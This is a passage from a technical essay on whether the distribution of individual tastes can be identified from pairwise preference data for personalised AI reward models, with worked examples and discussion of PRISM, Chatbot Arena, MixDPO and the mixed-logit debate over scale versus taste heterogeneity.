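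The individual coefficients can be very different in another basis. In an earlier example, 80% of people had coefficients of 2 on length and 1 on sources, and 20% had −3 and 4. If we keep length as the first feature but make the second the number of sources plus three times the length, the majority's coefficients become −1 and 1, and the minority's become −15 and 4. Everyone now has a negative coefficient on length, although 80% still prefer the longer of two answers with the same number of sources. This is because the coefficient now measures the effect of extra length when the second feature stays constant, which means three fewer sources for each extra unit of length.

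For any two actual responses, the distribution of β′z is the same in every basis, so we can still ask how many people prefer one response to the other, how strongly, and how much they would gain from personalisation. The Carleman condition, the coefficients' independence from features, and an open set around zero also carry over from one basis to another. The signs of single coefficients and the correlations between them depend on the basis. Statistical independence between coefficients does too, so the remedy Bajari and colleagues suggest for pairwise data has no clear justification when training has picked the features.

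### Reward models with shared features

Several recent systems learn a small set of features shared by all users and a separate vector of weights for each user, which is the random-coefficient model with learned features. The system in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) first learns the features from users who judge the same pairs. It then estimates a new user's weights from a few answers and steers a language model towards responses that suit that user.

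If we knew the probability that each user prefers each response in each pair, the matrix of log-odds would equal the users' weights times the pairs' feature differences. Shenfeld and colleagues note that inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between these two factors leaves the product unchanged. They add a penalty on large weights, which stabilises training and helps to fix the scale. But a rotation doesn't change the length of any weight vector, so the penalty doesn't determine a unique basis.

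Having several users judge the same pairs matters more. If each pair had only one judge, a sufficiently flexible network could give every user the same weights and attribute every difference in taste to the responses. For this reason, Shenfeld and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for most available data sets. In PRISM, for instance, different users don't judge the same prompts, so the researchers added simulated annotations until each prompt had 50.

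They also tested the method on 28 volunteers, using features learned from simulated users. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs. They used the first 15 to estimate the weights, and the other 15 to compare a personalised response with GPT-4o's default. Volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 77%. This is good evidence that a few answers provide useful information about a person, but it is not evidence about the basis, because every basis leads to the same rewards and responses.

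*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, and reports better predictions for new users than earlier methods. The restriction bounds the weights, which satisfies the Carleman condition, and makes their sum positive for every user, which satisfies the half-space condition. If the features were known and varied freely, one pairwise answer per person would therefore identify F.

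But a user with non-negative weights can express a dislike only if some feature has the opposite sign. Let the first feature be b times the length and the second −b times the length. Population C is then 60% users with weights (1, 0) and 40% with (0, 1), and population D is 20% users with (1, 0) and 80% with (½, ½). The two features always add up to zero, so they don't fill an open set, and anonymous pairwise answers again can't distinguish C from D. Bose and colleagues have several answers from each user, which can distinguish the two populations.

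Barreto and colleagues also learn common features and record which rater gave each answer. In their experiments, their method's advantage over a single reward model grew with the number of raters and with how much the raters' preferences differed. They derive a bound on the gap between a model's average error in the training data and its error in the population. With a fixed number of raters, some of the gap can remain however many answers each rater gives. For a fixed budget of answers, the bound is smallest when each answer comes from a separately drawn rater. This design is sensible for estimating the error of a given model, but with pairwise comparisons it would leave a developer without the repeated answers from each rater that are needed to distinguish C from D.

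*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier systems for treating each user's estimated weights as exact. The same objection applies to estimating F from a histogram of such weights. If every annotator is indifferent, the true standard deviation of the coefficients is zero. But if each annotator judges ten pairs with z = 1, the estimated coefficients have a standard deviation of about 0.7, even excluding the rare annotator who gives the same verdict all ten times.

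The setting closest to the theorem is in Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, where the features are known and the weights come from an unknown distribution. The paper argues that a transformer can't adapt correctly to a new person from binary choices alone, even with unlimited data. Its proof, however, concerns a network with one layer of linear attention. This network codes each verdict as +1 or −1, multiplies it by z and averages the results. For a person with coefficients β the average tends to

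μ(β) = E[tanh(β′z/2) z]

The network then applies a fixed matrix to μ(β), but μ is not linear, so no fixed matrix can recover β for everyone. However, whenever z varies in every direction, μ is the gradient of a strictly convex function, so two people with different β never have the same μ(β). Ordinary logistic regression on the same answers would recover β, so the limit that Sun and colleagues prove comes from the architecture rather than from binary choices.

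The table compares the four systems on the assumptions that matter for identifying F.

| System | Features | Weights | Do all users face the same distribution of pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Learned | Any size, with a penalty | Not when earlier answers determine the next question |
| Bose and colleagues | Learned | Non-negative, adding up to one | Depends on the data set |
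| Barreto and colleagues | Learned | Any size | Not assumed |
| Sun and colleagues | Known | Any size | Yes, by assumption |

The first entry in the last column is a drawback of an efficient method. Shenfeld and colleagues choose each new question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights, and 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. This doesn't harm that user's estimate, but people with different tastes end up judging different pairs, so the share who prefer the first response at a given z is no longer an average over all of F.

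### Varying a few attributes by design

The assumptions are most plausible for a few attributes that people can name and a developer can control. Chidambaram and colleagues motivate their linear model with annotators who weigh relevance, informativeness and style differently. A developer could take one answer to each prompt, rewrite it to vary its length, formality and number of sources, and assign the versions to annotators at random. The attributes would then vary separately, and the basis would have a clear meaning because the developer chose it.

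Length can take hundreds of values, nearly a continuous range. The number of sources takes only a few, so the data may only give bounds on the distribution of its coefficient. The developer can work out in advance how wide the bounds would be by assuming a plausible population, computing its choice shares on the planned menus and running the linear programme. If the bounds are too wide, the plan needs more menus.

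Rewriting a response to make it longer may also add facts, and the coefficient on length then includes people's taste for facts as well as for length. To separate the two tastes, some versions should add words without adding facts.

The same data can test the linear index. If utility is linear in the number of words, the share who prefer 200 words to 100 must equal the share who prefer 300 to 200, for any F. If people respond to proportional differences instead, the first share should equal the share who prefer 400 words to 200, and the logarithm of length is the better feature. Neither check requires estimating F, so the developer can choose the scale of each attribute before estimating how tastes vary.

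## Users who write their own prompts

Every identification argument so far has used the same F for every menu. If people with different tastes judge different pairs, the share that prefers the first response at feature difference z is

P(z) = ∫ σ(β′z) f(β | z) dβ

where f(β | z) describes only the people who judged pairs with that difference. Each share now restricts its own distribution and tells us nothing about the others. Any shares strictly between 0 and 1 fit, because everyone who judged pairs with difference z could have β′z equal to the log-odds of P(z). This kind of dependence is likely when users write their own prompts, since a person's interests influence both what they ask and what they like in an answer.

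### When the data refute independence

Suppose half the users have a coefficient of 2 on length and only see pairs that differ in length by two units. The other half have a coefficient of −2 and only see pairs that differ by half a unit. Users then choose the longer answer 98.2% of the time at z = 2, which is σ(4), and 26.9% of the time at z = 0.5, which is σ(−1).

No single F gives both shares. At z = 2, anyone with a negative coefficient picks the longer answer less than half the time. If a fraction p of the population had negative coefficients, the overall share picking the longer answer would be below 1 − p/2, so p can be at most 3.6%. At z = 0.5, people without negative coefficients pick the longer answer at least half the time, so the overall share must be at least 0.964 × 0.5, or about 48%. The exact minimum is higher, at 73.1%, which is the share if everyone has a coefficient of 2.

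The data therefore refute the model, but they don't show which assumption is wrong. Everyone might have the same tastes, disliking a little extra length but liking a lot of it, in which case the wrong assumption would be the linear index. Showing each group some of the other group's pairs would settle the question.

An analyst who does not assume independence can still bound some quantities. By the same reasoning, at most 3.6% of the people who judged the large differences have negative coefficients, and at least 46% of those who judged the small ones do. If the two groups are equally large, the share of all users with negative coefficients is between 23% and 52%, a range that includes the true share of 50%.

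### A wrong distribution that fits

The contradiction disappears if at least 37% of the comparisons at each size come from the other group, because a single F then fits both shares. At 37%, about 69% of people in that F have a coefficient of 1.16 and 31% practically always choose the shorter answer, whereas the true coefficients are 2 for half of people and −2 for the other half.

Observing menus with more than two values of z need not expose the error. Suppose again that every user has a coefficient of 2 or −2, and that users who dislike length tend to ask factual questions, for which both answers are short and differ little in length. Among users who judge a pair with difference z, let the share with a coefficient of 2 be [3 + tanh²(z/2)]/4.

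| Difference in length (z) | Judges with a coefficient of 2 | Share preferring the longer answer | Share if everyone had a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 89.5% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% |

The last two columns agree exactly at every z, so a Bradley–Terry model with a coefficient of 1 fits perfectly and predicts held-out comparisons as well as any model can. Among the people who judge pairs with z = 1, one in five strongly dislikes long answers, but a developer who relies on this model would conclude that everyone mildly likes them. Randomising which response appears first doesn't help, because the dependence involves only the size of the difference.

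Three responses don't solve the problem either. Let x be the length of one response while the other two stay at zero. Because f(β | x) now changes with x, the second derivative of its share at x = 0 gains a term:

P″(0) = (2/27) (E[β² | x = 0] + 6 · dE[β | x]/dx)

This problem has the same form as the one with squared length in the previous section. If 75% of the people at x = 0 have a coefficient of 2 and the rest have −2, the average is 1 and the average square is 4. But if the average coefficient falls by half a unit for each unit of x, the term in brackets is 4 − 3 = 1. An analyst who assumes independence then computes a variance of 1 − 1² = 0 and concludes that everyone has the same coefficient.

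### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

Chidambaram and colleagues rely on random assignment of prompts for independence. Random assignment also makes every type of annotator equally likely to face any given prompt, so EM-DPO can ignore the prompts when it infers an annotator's type. Two of the best-known public data sets don't assign prompts at random.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes conversations between 1,500 participants and 21 language models on topics the participants chose. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two on anything, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four responses from different models. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and in every later turn the participant rated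 two responses from that model.

On Chatbot Arena, also known as LM Arena, visitors can enter any prompt. They see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Visitors who can't decide may continue the conversation until they can pick a winner. This rule alone can make the differences between the answers people vote on depend on their tastes, since people with weak tastes may need to see larger differences before they vote.

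Self-written prompts violate independence only if they are related to tastes and also affect the differences between responses. There is good evidence that prompts affect these differences. When Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b, GPT-4 won 97% of comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations. The feature differences between the two models' responses therefore vary greatly between a programmer and a film fan.

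The evidence that prompts are related to tastes is less direct. Kirk and colleagues regressed the topic of each conversation on the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. After controlling for the type of conversation, 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, for example, and participants from the United States asked more about abortion than those from any other region. But in 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the participants who wrote the prompts were at least as diverse as a random sample would be. The regression also measures demographic traits rather than tastes for length or tone, so it shows only that people with different backgrounds ask somewhat different questions.

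Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, come closer to studying tastes. They took the 115 users in a public Arena data set who had voted at least 25 times, and predicted each user's ratings of 20 models from the topics and style of the user's prompts. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores, compared with predicting the average rating for everyone. But they tested only 18 users, and had chosen their networks' design to do well on those same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller. Even a real improvement wouldn't prove that tastes differ, because a programmer and a film fan who want the same things from an answer may still prefer different models when they ask about different subjects.

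Tastes and options can also be related because both change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counts 205 models that Arena had silently retired, so visitors see different pairs from one year to the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that never changed. For the same pair of models, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month from an average of 17%, including among returning voters. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

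This is reassuring for an analyst who uses only the votes for a winner. But using "both are bad" as the outside option in the theorem would be a problem, because newer models would face stricter judges, so their features would be related to the value of the outside option. Chen and colleagues also note that Arena derives its voter identifiers from network addresses. Two people who share an address therefore look like one person whose answers are linked.

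### Questions that depend on earlier answers

PRISM's later turns are a clear example of adaptive selection. If people in population C, where 60% like length and 40% dislike it equally strongly, first choose between a long-winded and a terse model with bz = 2, then 92% of those who continue with the long-winded model like length, compared with 17% of those who continue with the terse one. A share computed from later turns with either model therefore describes a selected group.

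Such a rule does no harm if the analyst keeps each person's answers together and knows the rule. Let y₁ and y₂ be a person's two answers, and let q(z₂ | z₁, y₁) be the probability that the system shows difference z₂ after answer y₁ to a pair with difference z₁. How often we observe y₁, z₂ and y₂ after showing z₁ is then

q(z₂ | z₁, y₁) · E[P(y₁ | β, z₁) P(y₂ | β, z₂)]

The second question depends on tastes only through the first answer, which the data record, so q can be taken outside the average over tastes. Dividing by q leaves the probability of two linked answers, from which F can be recovered, as shown in an earlier section. The same correction works when a system picks each question to learn as much as possible about the user, which Liu and colleagues describe as common in preference collection. The correction requires every relevant question to have some chance of appearing after every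 answer. PRISM doesn't meet this requirement, since a participant never continues with a model they rated below another. Participants also write their own next message, which may depend on tastes that the earlier ratings don't reveal.

Arena's selection rule, by contrast, uses the votes of all users to favour pairs of models whose win rates are still uncertain. It doesn't adapt to the individual voter. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability, so the scores reflect an even mix of model pairs. This weighting can't correct for differences in who asks which questions.

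### Skipped tasks

Even if the developer assigns every task at random, annotators who skip tasks can create dependence between tastes and the differences z in the answered pairs. Let r(β, z) be the probability that a person with coefficients β answers a pair with difference z. Among those who answer such a pair, the distribution of tastes is proportional to r(β, z) f(β).

If people in population C who dislike length skip half of the pairs with bz = 2, the share of recorded choices that favor the longer answer rises from 57.6% to 69.0% at those pairs. If they skip half of all pairs, the people who make a choice are 75% those who like length and 25% those who dislike it at every z. Independence then holds within that group, and the data can identify its distribution of tastes, but this differs from the distribution among everyone the developer recruited. Skipping that depends only on the pair,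 such as when a response fails to load, affects neither independence nor the distribution of tastes among those who choose.

Discarding ties and "both are bad" votes has the same effect as skipping. Indifferent people declare more ties, so they make up a smaller share of the remaining votes, and how much smaller depends on z. A developer should therefore record every pair that annotators saw, including those where they didn't pick a winner.

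### Conditioning on what the developer knows about users

Suppose β is independent of z among people with the same observed traits c, such as age, profession and reason for using the model. The identification argument then applies within each group and gives F(β | c). Averaging these distributions, weighted by group size, gives F.

The traits have to account for all the dependence between tastes and features, and each group has to see the full range of menus. In the refutation example, knowing each user's group would remove the contradiction but leave only one share per group, and many distributions of tastes fit a single share.

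Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, show how this situation affects reward models. In their example, one group of annotators judges helpfulness and mostly writes requests for help, while another judges harmlessness and mostly writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They simulated this with an extended version of Anthropic's HH data, varied how closely the annotator's objective matched the type of prompt, and included each annotator's objective in the reward models' inputs.

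When the match was perfect, all three reward models they tried predicted less than 55% of verdicts correctly for prompts of the type the annotator would not have written. Accuracy on these prompts rose as the match weakened. A network with shared features and a separate output for each objective did better than a standard one, and training the shared features not to reveal the objective helped further, but neither change made up for the missing overlap. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also had the advantage of knowing each annotator's objective exactly, which developers rarely do.

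### Randomising the prompts or the responses

Assigning prompts at random removes the effect of users choosing their own prompts, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population the gold standard. But annotators then judge answers to questions they would never ask. A layperson who compares two technical answers about a drug may go by length or tone, while the doctors who ask such questions would check the dose. Random assignment correctly identifies the distribution of tastes for the assigned prompts, but that distribution may not predict well how people respond to answers to their own questions.

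A developer can instead let users write their prompts and randomise the features of the responses. If the differences in length, tone and so on are drawn from the same distribution for every prompt, z is independent of the user's tastes, and P(z) is again an average over a single F. In the population from the table above, users who dislike length would then also see pairs with large differences in length, and the share preferring the longer answer would no longer follow σ(z).

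Arena's random choice of two models isn't enough for this, because the features of their answers still depend on the prompt. The developer would have to control the features directly, which some prompts make difficult. For example, an answer that names the capital of France can't be 300 words long without padding. PRISM's designers told the models to answer in at most 50 words, partly so that length wouldn't confound preferences, but the limit leaves little variation from which to learn tastes for length.

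Randomising responses also doesn't separate differences between prompts from differences between people. The same person may want a short summary and a long story. If half the prompts ask for summaries and half for stories, the estimated F will show two groups even when all users have identical tastes. To separate the two, the developer needs several prompts from each user or several users on each prompt. PRISM contains some nearly identical prompts from different users. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, but fourteen people are far too few to estimate a distribution. Kirk and colleagues did find that preferences still differed between people when the dialogue was the same.

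### Instruments

An instrument may help when the developer can influence the features but not control them. Suppose the developer chooses at random whether to ask the model for a small or a large difference in length between its two responses. The actual difference z also depends on the prompt, and so perhaps on the user's tastes, but the request depends on neither.

In the simplest version, a single number η summarises how the user's prompt affects z, and z rises with η under every request, so a pair's rank among those produced under the same request determines its η. For example, two pairs produced under different requests have the same η if each pair's difference is at the 70th percentile for its request. Among users with equal η, only the random request changes z, so tastes are independent of z. The identification argument then gives F(β | η), and averaging over η gives F. The requests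 must vary enough to move z over an open range at every η. Two requests would not be enough, because they would give only two values of z at each η.

Fox and Gandhi extend this two-equation structure, in which one equation determines the features and the other determines the choice. They allow people to differ in how they respond to the instrument, even in direction, and allow those who respond strongly to the instrument to respond strongly to the feature too. This describes users who write prompts better, but Fox and Gandhi still assume finitely many types.

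The instruments in Berry and Haile address prices that depend on hidden product qualities. A similar problem arises in preference data when a longer answer also contains more correct facts. Users who write prompts that reflect their tastes create a different problem. Berry and Haile warn that their model would typically not be appropriate when a treatment depends on unobserved traits of the individual, as these prompts do.

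The conversation instructions in PRISM could serve as a practical instrument. Asking participants to discuss values or controversy strongly changed what they wrote about, and climate change was the only topic equally common under all three instructions. Participants chose the order themselves, but a future study could assign the instruction at random. The instruction would have to affect verdicts only through the responses. If asking people to discuss controversy also made them more critical, it would change their tastes and would not be a valid instrument.

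### Annotators and users

Even when independence holds, a developer can learn the wrong tastes if the annotators differ from the eventual users. Suppose 90% of AI hobbyists and 30% of other people like long answers, and the coefficient on length is b for those who like them and −b for everyone else. If half the annotators are hobbyists, 60% of annotators like length and their average coefficient is 0.2b. If only a tenth of the eventual users are hobbyists, 36% of users like length and their average is −0.28b. Collecting more choices from the same annotators would make the developer more certain that answers should be longer, even though users on average prefer shorter ones.

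Chiang and colleagues expect Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar site run by the French government, reports that its volunteers tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools. It adds that visitors to such sites may write short prompts to test the models rather than do real tasks, so both the people and their questions may be unrepresentative.

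Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to measure how much the choice of annotators matters. They took the model that each small group of participants rated highest on average and computed how well it suited a wider population. For the United States, models chosen by 100 men tended to suit the general population less well than models chosen by a representative sample of 100 people. Models chosen by 100 white participants tended to suit the population as a whole better but non-white participants less well.

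If annotators and users with the same traits have the same tastes, the developer can correct the estimate by weighting F(β | c) by each group's share among users instead of its share among annotators. This requires some annotators from every group of users. PRISM's British and American samples approximate the census by age, ethnicity and gender, but everyone in them is a paid online worker who volunteered for the study. Weighting by demographics can't correct for differences in taste between these volunteers and other people of the same age, ethnicity and gender.

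## Annotators who differ in how consistently they choose

Some annotators read both responses twice before choosing, while others only glance at them. A logit model can represent this as a difference in the size of the noise, but its usual form assumes that the noise is the same size for everyone. To relax this assumption, we can write a person's utility as β′ψⱼ + sεⱼ, where s > 0 is the scale of that person's noise. Dividing utility by s does not change any choice, so the person prefers the first of two responses with probability σ(β′z/s). Choices therefore depend on β and s only through θ = β/s, and the F that the earlier arguments identify is the distribution of θ.

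In population K below, people differ in how strongly they feel about length. In population L, everyone feels equally strongly, but those who like length choose less consistently.

| | Population K | Population L |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who like length | coefficient 1, noise scale 1 | coefficient 2, noise scale 2 |
| 40% who dislike length | coefficient −2, noise scale 1 | coefficient −2, noise scale 1 |
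| Share preferring the longer answer at z = 1 | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Share at z = 2 | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Average gain when every answer is one unit longer | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Rankings, larger menus and linked answers can't separate K from L, because the probability of any sequence of choices by one person also depends only on θ. Showing people the same pair twice measures how often they contradict themselves, but a weak taste and a large noise term produce the same contradictions.

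A developer who averages θ gets −0.2 in both populations and so shortens the answers in both, which is the right decision for K but the wrong one for L. The average of θ weights each person's tastes by 1/s, so more consistent annotators count for more. The distribution of θ still correctly predicts how the same people would choose from new menus under the same conditions.

### Directions and ratios

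Because s is positive, θ′z has the same sign as β′z, so we can still learn what share of people would prefer each response if there were no noise (60% prefer the longer one in both K and L). With enough answers from one person, we can also learn which response suits that person. We can't learn how much one person gains from personalisation compared with another.

Ratios of a person's coefficients are also unaffected by how consistently that person chooses. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, shows that a factor multiplying all of someone's coefficients cancels from every ratio between them. In transport studies the usual ratio is the value of travel time, which is the coefficient on time divided by the coefficient on cost. Hess notes that any other attribute could replace cost in the denominator.

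Suppose each person in K and L values a unit of accuracy as strongly as they like or dislike a unit of length. An extra unit of length is then equivalent to gaining one unit of accuracy for 60% of people and to losing one for the other 40%. The average is a gain of 0.2 units of accuracy in both populations. But averaging these amounts treats a unit of accuracy as equally valuable to everyone. That is true in L, while in K the people who dislike length value accuracy twice as much as the others do. We can't determine from choices whether a unit of accuracy is equally valuable to everyone.

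Differences in noise also affect what we can infer about observed groups. Suppose richer travellers give up more money to save an hour. Either they care less about money or they care more about time. A logit that assumes equal noise can distinguish these explanations, but Hess notes that they become indistinguishable if the noise scale may also vary with income.

Differences in consistency can also make tastes look correlated when they aren't. If everyone has the same β and only s varies, the coefficients in θ are perfectly correlated. *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (Hess and Train, 2017) gives the example of buyers of efficient appliances who are offered rebates and loans. Some buyers respond to any financial incentive, which makes the two coefficients positively correlated. Others dislike borrowing and prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation, and differences in consistency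 raise it. An estimated correlation of 0.3 combines all three effects, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

### The dispute over scale and taste

Choice modellers have argued about this since the late 1990s, when Louviere and others suggested that much of what mixed logits report as varied tastes is really varied noise. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model with both. A person's coefficients are

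c·m + [γ + (1 − γ)c]·η

where m is the vector of average coefficients, c is a log-normal scale factor with mean 1, η is a normally distributed personal deviation, and γ, between 0 and 1, controls how far c also stretches that deviation. They fitted it to ten surveys on choices such as medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery and holidays. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with random scale beat the ordinary mixed logit with normal coefficients in all ten. It was better at describing people who decide almost entirely on one attribute and people who choose almost at random.

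Fiebig and colleagues concede that varying noise is observationally equivalent to coefficients that rise and fall in proportion. They can still estimate the spread of c because they assume particular distributional shapes for c and η. In 20 simulated data sets, estimates of the parameter for this spread averaged 0.891, against a true value of 0.890, but the data were simulated using exactly those shapes.

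Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, reply that the better fit comes from a more flexible distribution of θ. Their data are 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between two routes differing in travel time and cost. The table gives each model's log-likelihood; a higher (less negative) value means a better fit.

| Distribution of the two coefficients | Without random scale | With log-normal scale |
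|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Log-normal, independent | −9,463 | −9,326 |
| Log-normal, correlated | −9,327 | −9,324 |

Random scale improves the fit by 307 points in the first row, for one extra parameter, and by almost nothing in the last row. The first result alone looks like strong evidence that noise varies. But the product of two log-normal variables is log-normal, so a random scale only adds the same variance to the logarithm of both coefficients, which correlated log-normals already allow. For the same reason, the two log-normal models with random scale can produce exactly the same distributions of θ, even though the estimated standard deviation of the logarithm of scale is 1.86 in one and 0.12 in the other.

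I find no way to rescue the scale estimates from this example.

 The independence assumption alone produces the first figure, because it leaves random scale as the only possible source of the correlation between the coefficients.

Hess and Rose also fitted a model in which only the scale varies and everyone makes the same trade-offs. It improved on the plain logit by 1,121 points, but the estimated value of travel time fell from about 38 to 9 kroner an hour. Differences in noise alone don't change the ratios of coefficients, but a model that treats differences in taste as differences in noise can still get those ratios badly wrong. Hess and Train add that the scale parameter in such a model captures whatever variation in tastes exists.

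To separate differences in scale from differences in tastes, Hess and Rose recommend explaining scale by observed characteristics or adding a second measurement that depends on scale. They warn that either approach may also capture things other than scale. Response times could serve as the second measurement, but *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* relies on a decision boundary that all annotators share, which it equates with a common noise scale in the Bradley–Terry model.

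### MixDPO

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, apply a scale-only model to language models. In DPO, the margin Δr between two responses is the difference in ln(π/π₀), where π is the model in training and π₀ the starting model. The probability that an annotator prefers the first response is σ(κΔr), with the sensitivity κ usually fixed at 0.1. MixDPO makes κ a random positive number and minimises

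−E[ln E_κ σ(κΔr)]

where the outer average runs over the recorded comparisons and Δr is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. Training adjusts the language model and the distribution of κ together.

One version gives κ a log-normal distribution and approximates the inner average with 16 random draws. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has a series formula. Both distributions start with a mean of about 0.12. Imai and colleagues trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on PRISM, the English part of Community Alignment, and Anthropic's HH. GPT-4 Turbo compared their answers with those of a model that had received only supervised training, and the table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the new model's answer.

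| Data and model | Ordinary DPO | Log-normal κ | Gamma κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The headline gain of 11.2 points is for the gamma version in the first row, but the same version loses 11 and 17 points on HH. In a second set of results in the appendix, the first-row gain is only 5.3 points. The appendix also compares learning the distribution of κ with keeping it fixed. At the learning rate used in the table, learning it gave better results in seven of twelve comparisons, so the win rates are weak evidence that the learned spread describes real annotators.

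### Separating sensitivity from the margin

Imai and colleagues interpret the learned variance of κ as a measure of how much preference strength varies in a data set. The variance fell quickly on HH and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment, which fits their expectation that HH is more homogeneous.

But the units of κ are arbitrary. If we halve every κ and double every margin, all predicted probabilities stay the same, while the variance of κ falls to a quarter of its value. On HH the mean of κ fell along with the variance, so part of the difference may be a change of units. The standard deviation divided by the mean would be a better measure. Doubling the margins also produces a language model that has moved further from π₀. The labels can't determine how far it should move, and in ordinary DPO the developer decides this by choosing κ. Fixing the mean of κ would return that decision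 to the developer.

Identifying the shape of the distribution of κ is a separate problem, because training also fits the margins. Suppose half the annotators have κ = 1 and half have κ = 3. A margin of 1 then gives a share of 84.2%, but a margin of 1.67 gives the same share if everyone has κ = 1. If each prompt has only two responses and the margins are unrestricted, every distribution of κ fits equally well.

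Comparisons among three responses to the same prompt restrict the margins, because the margin between the first and third must equal the sum of the margins between the first and second and between the second and third. If 84.2% of choices favor the first response over the second, and the same share favor the second over the third, then the share favoring the first over the third is 96.6% when everyone has the same κ and 93.9% in the mixed population. With enough such chains, over a continuous range of margins, we can recover the curve E[σ(κΔr)] up to the units of Δr. Since κ is positive, the calculation for log-normal coefficients then gives the distribution of κ, again up to units.

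Requiring κ to be positive guarantees that the model satisfies the half-space condition, but this helps only if the condition is true of the annotators. A model with one shared reward and non-negative sensitivities can represent population D, where nobody dislikes length, but not population C, where 40% do. The two populations produce identical anonymous pairwise data, so the model would represent C's sharp disagreement as widespread indifference. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

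PRISM and Community Alignment identify their annotators, which offers a remedy. MixDPO averages over κ separately for each comparison, as if the same person drew a new sensitivity every time. The standard mixed logit for repeated choices keeps a person's κ constant and averages the probability of all their answers together:

−Σᵢ ln E_κ[∏ₜ σ(κΔrᵢₜ)]

where i is the annotator and t the comparison. With κ equal to 1 or 3, about 470 annotators who each judge two pairs with a margin of 1 would be enough for the covariance between their verdicts to reach two standard errors. Linked answers would also expose population C. If everyone agreed on which answer was better, at most 25% could choose the worse one twice, since even an indifferent person does so only a quarter of the time. In C at bz = 2, more than 30% choose the shorter answer twice and even more choose the longer one twice.

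These remedies recover the distribution of κ relative to its mean, but they don't show whether a person with a low κ cares little or chooses carelessly.

### Noise that isn't logistic

If the noise isn't logistic, an analyst who assumes it is will attribute the difference to tastes. Suppose everyone has a coefficient of 2 on accuracy, but one answer in ten is a random click. The share preferring the more accurate response is then 0.05 + 0.9σ(2z). The share is the same in population G, where 10% of people don't care about accuracy and 90% have a coefficient of 2. With one pairwise answer per person, the analyst will therefore recover an F in which 10% of people are indifferent to accuracy, even though everyone has a coefficient of 2.

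With three responses, even the computed variance of tastes depends on the assumed shape of the noise. If the noise terms are independent standard normal variables and one feature of the first response varies, the first two derivatives of that response's share at zero are E[β]/(2√π) and E[β²]/(2π√3). An analyst who assumes a logit model divides them by 2/9 and 2/27, and gets 1.27 E[β] for the mean and 1.24 E[β²] for the average square. If everyone has a coefficient of 1, the computed variance is −0.37, which is impossible and so reveals an error. But if the coefficients have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.55, the computed variance is almost exactly zero, and the analyst wrongly concludes that everyone has the same coefficient.

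Two linked pairwise answers are more robust. Suppose the noise difference has an unknown distribution with density g > 0 at zero, the same for everyone and independent between answers. The slopes of the choice share at zero are then gE[βₖ], and the cross derivatives between the two answers are g²E[βₖβₗ]. The factor g cancels from the correlation between any two coefficients and from the ratio of a coefficient's standard deviation to its mean. In the example with random clicks, this calculation correctly gives a standard deviation of zero, while in population G it gives a third of the mean. If the noise scale differs between people, however, these are the correlations and relative spreads of θ, and differences in consistency still look like differences in taste.

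## Estimating the distribution from a finite sample

Identification assumes exact choice shares. Shares estimated from a finite sample contain error, and in a logit model a tiny error in the shares can cause a large error in the estimated distribution of tastes, F. This sensitivity makes the estimation problem ill-posed, even in designs that identify F.

### What the logistic curve hides

Suppose length is the only feature. In a smooth population, coefficients are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. In a clustered population, they have density

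f(β) · [1 + sin(πβ)]

where f is the same normal density. People in the clustered population gather around −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5, and nobody has a coefficient of −0.5 or 1.5. About 31% have a coefficient between 0 and 1, and 5% have one between 1 and 2. In the smooth population these figures are 19% and 15%. The table shows the share preferring the longer answer and the number of comparisons at which the gap between the populations reaches two standard errors.

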